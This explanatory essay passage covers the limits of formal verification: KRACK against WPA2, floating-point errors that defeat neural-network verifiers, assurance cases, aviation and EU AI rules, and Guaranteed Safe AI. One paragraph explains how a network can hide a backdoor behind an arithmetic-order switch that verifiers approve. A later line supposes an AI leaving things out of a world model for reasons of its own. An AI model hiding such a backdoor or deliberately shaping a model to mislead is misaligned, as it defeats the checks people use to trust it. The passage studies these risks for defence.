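When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the 4-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. The handshake resisted attack for over a decade, apart from password guessing. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret, and had separately proved that the encryption protocol is secure. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, then broke the combination:

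1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and starts counting packets from the beginning. It sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.

The counter matters because the phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a string of bits calculated from the key and the packet's number. If a number repeats, so does the string. Suppose the phone uses the string 1011 to encrypt two packets, 0110 and 0011. It flips each packet's bits wherever the string has a 1, which gives 1101 and 1000. An attacker can see that these differ in the second and fourth places, so the original packets differ there too. An attacker who can guess the first packet, which may be a routine message, can then read the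 second without learning the key.

Both theorems were still true. The attacker never got the key, and the encryption was secure as long as no packet number repeated under the same key. But the handshake proof didn't guarantee that condition, because it didn't cover when the phone installs the key. An attack tree drawn from those proofs would have had no leaf for "make the phone install its key twice".

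*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) later presented the first formal model detailed enough to detect these attacks. The standard runs to more than three thousand pages, and the analysis took about twelve person-months. The attacks reappear when the countermeasures are left out of the model, which is good evidence that it represents the right mechanism. The researchers proved that the attacks no longer work when certain countermeasures are included. They built the model only after Vanhoef had shown what it needed to contain.

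### Arithmetic on a real chip

The proofs about neural networks have a problem of their own. Mathematically, weights and inputs are real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. The order of operations can therefore change the answer:

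```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) started with an existing network that a verifier had certified as robust around certain inputs. They searched for nearby inputs that rounding errors would cause the network to misclassify, and found counterexamples to the robustness result. They also constructed networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results.

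Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic. For example, a network could use the sum above as a switch that selects good behaviour when it is 1. The sum is always 1 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would approve the network. On a chip that adds in the first order, the sum is 0 and the network could do something else. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable. A dishonest supplier could use this method to hide a backdoor without the cryptography that undetectable backdoors rely on.

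An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch, and a safety margin covers ordinary rounding. If the lock rejects everyone whose score is below 0, the manufacturer can prove that certain scores stay below −0.1 and then show that rounding always adds less than 0.1. Jia and Rinard similarly recommend that verifiers model rounding either exactly or with a conservative allowance. Szász and colleagues warn that guaranteeing the deployed machine's output takes far more computation, because its arithmetic may vary between runs.

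### From evidence to a claim

Engineers who seek approval for a system rarely present a theorem by itself. They often include it in an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety or security. For a lock with both a camera and a keypad, part of one might look like this:

- The safe is secure enough for contents worth up to $50,000
  - The door never opens without the right PIN
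    - Refinement proof for the controller
    - Tests showing that only the controller can move the bolt
  - The network rarely accepts a stranger
    - Three million trials without a false acceptance
    - Attempts by a hired team to fool the camera
  - No other attack is worth a thief's while
    - Attack tree with the cost of each attack
    - Independent search for missing branches

The refinement proof strongly supports one sub-claim, but its assumptions become claims that need their own evidence. Here, the tests of the bolt support an assumption that the proof can't establish. The attack tree helps organise the argument about threats. But blocking every attack in the tree supports the last sub-claim only if the tree is nearly complete, which also needs an argument.

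An assurance case makes such gaps easier to see, but it can't make people look for them. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case should have identified the danger, and that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

### What aviation authorities ask for

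None of the main rules and standards for learned components requires a formal proof about them. European aviation guidance comes closest to giving credit for one.

Aviation standards expect developers to write requirements and trace the code back to them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that this doesn't work for a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise also becomes useless. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

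The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. Its March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance rather than law, lists many objectives for doing this. Developers have to justify their training method and test the finished network on separate data, including rare cases and adversarial inputs. They must also check whether converting the network for the aircraft's computer changes its behaviour, which addresses part of the floating-point problem. EASA won't yet accept a network that keeps learning in flight.

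One objective sounds almost like a theorem. Developers should give a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate during development and in operation. EASA cites a classic bound for *N* training examples, which holds with probability 1 − *δ*:

```
gap  <  √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )
```

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of network can label in every possible way. Suppose *d* is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, and the developers have a million examples. With 95% confidence, the gap is then below 23 percentage points, so a network with a 1% error rate in training might have an error rate of almost 24% in use. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples.

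EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful, and suggests using a large test set instead. A million test examples not used in training would put the true error rate within about 0.14 percentage points of the measured one, regardless of the network's size. This figure doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

Formal methods appear under the objective on robustness. EASA calls them "promising" but considers them limited to "local evaluations", such as small changes to one photograph. Teuber and colleagues' two proofs about aircraft networks show that this was too pessimistic for small networks even in 2024. The use that EASA describes in most detail is for training rather than proof. Developers could have a solver search for inputs that fool the network, add them to the training data and retrain. Any earlier proof about the network would then need redoing.

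EASA has also tried out formal methods in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. Engineers applied them to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They checked its stability, its robustness and some of its intended behaviour, and concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks.

### Low stakes first

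Authorities assign each item in an aircraft a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only below level B. It also doesn't let developers give a network a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. At least for now, developers therefore seem unable to justify providing less evidence about a network by using the proofs that treat it as a component that may do anything. One would expect those proofs to justify it, because the network's own mistakes matter much less for safety if a verified monitor keeps the aircraft safe whatever the network advises.

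Such a proof could still help certify the rest of the system. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to aviation's main software standard, lets developers replace some tests of ordinary software with formal proofs. Developers could do this for the monitor while relying mostly on tests for the network.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. One of its first was a level D application from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants more attention to the finished network and less to the process that produced it. Among other things, the FAA asks how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A proved limit on that change, like the one in Hu and colleagues' networks, would be better evidence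 than any number of samples.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a new version of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no person present.

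In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) states that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This principle would help people who use language models to write refinement proofs, because Isabelle can verify a proof in this way, though not the definitions or the choice of theorem.

### The standard that leaves out attackers

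Developers also need a more detailed standard that both authorities accept. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing one called ARP6983 / ED-324. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has since listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

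The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. It sets objectives for requirements, data, training and verification. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That description is closer to a statistical claim than to an AG formula. The main activities they present don't include formal proof about the network.

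The standard does not cover information security, although a separate report on it is in preparation. A developer could therefore meet every objective without drawing an attack tree.

### Cars and the EU AI Act

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a voluntary, provisional document that may later become a full standard. Manufacturers who follow it have to argue that errors by the AI don't create an unreasonable risk, and support the argument with evidence about requirements, data, testing and monitoring on the road. A proof could form part of this evidence but isn't required. Manufacturers who include one can refer to ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

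Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article doesn't mention formal proof. The technical standards that go with the Act matter a lot, because a company that follows them is presumed to comply.

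The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Article 15 would cover the bank that refused Bob. It would probably not cover the lock, since the Act's category for remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Aircraft and cars come under their own laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents its proposed rules as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

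For the bank, a proof that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal could be useful evidence of robustness, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier is accurate enough. "Appropriate" is a legal standard, so regulators and courts will decide what it requires, and they could disagree about whether the same proof meets it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that developers of powerful AI should have to provide much stronger assurances than any of these rules demand. Their proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three parts:

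- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. Other people can check the proof.

Kammüller's method has the same form, with a Kripke structure as the world model, an AG formula as the specification and Isabelle as the verifier. But the proposal is much more ambitious. Its world model might describe a power grid or the spread of a disease, and its guarantee might be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

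Sceptics doubt that anybody can write such a world model for biology or human society. Uncertainty about the model also limits what a guarantee can show. Suppose a proof puts the chance of a disaster below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. If it does, the proof sets no limit on the risk, so it alone can't show that the overall risk is below about 1%. Proving a figure a thousand times smaller would hardly change this.

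Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of complete. Prebet and colleagues' envelope, for example, allows for the hardest possible braking by the car in front instead of predicting what its driver will do. This works when a cautious model still permits a useful action, such as keeping a longer distance. It fails for Alice's question about her medicines, because no advice is safe if the model allows for every possible reaction.

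Another reply is that developers can monitor the system and switch to a simple backup as soon as events contradict the model. That would reduce the 1%, but only for errors that give some warning and only where a safe backup exists. An autonomous car can usually slow down and stop, but a harmful drug design may show no sign of a problem until people have taken the drug.

AI could also write the world models, which would make the work much faster. It would do less to make the models trustworthy, because a proof checker cannot detect that a model of the immune system has left out a type of cell. People would have to find the omission by experiment, and they would need to be especially careful if they suspected that the AI had its own reasons for it.

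The proposal's first large test was Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned for one group of researchers to build a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A second group would train AI to help experts write the models and to develop verifiable systems, and a third would apply the results in critical settings.

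ARIA changed the plan in November 2025, cancelling the second part in its original form and putting more effort into the tools themselves. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to invest in specialised systems to use the tools. Nora Ammann has since succeeded David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, and issued a revised thesis. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

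This change moves the programme towards problems where a good world model is easiest to get, because engineers designed most of the relevant world. A program has a defined effect on a computer's memory, and a chip has a logic diagram. Success there would show that guarantees can work at a useful scale, but the sceptics' main objection is about biology and people, for which no such specifications exist.
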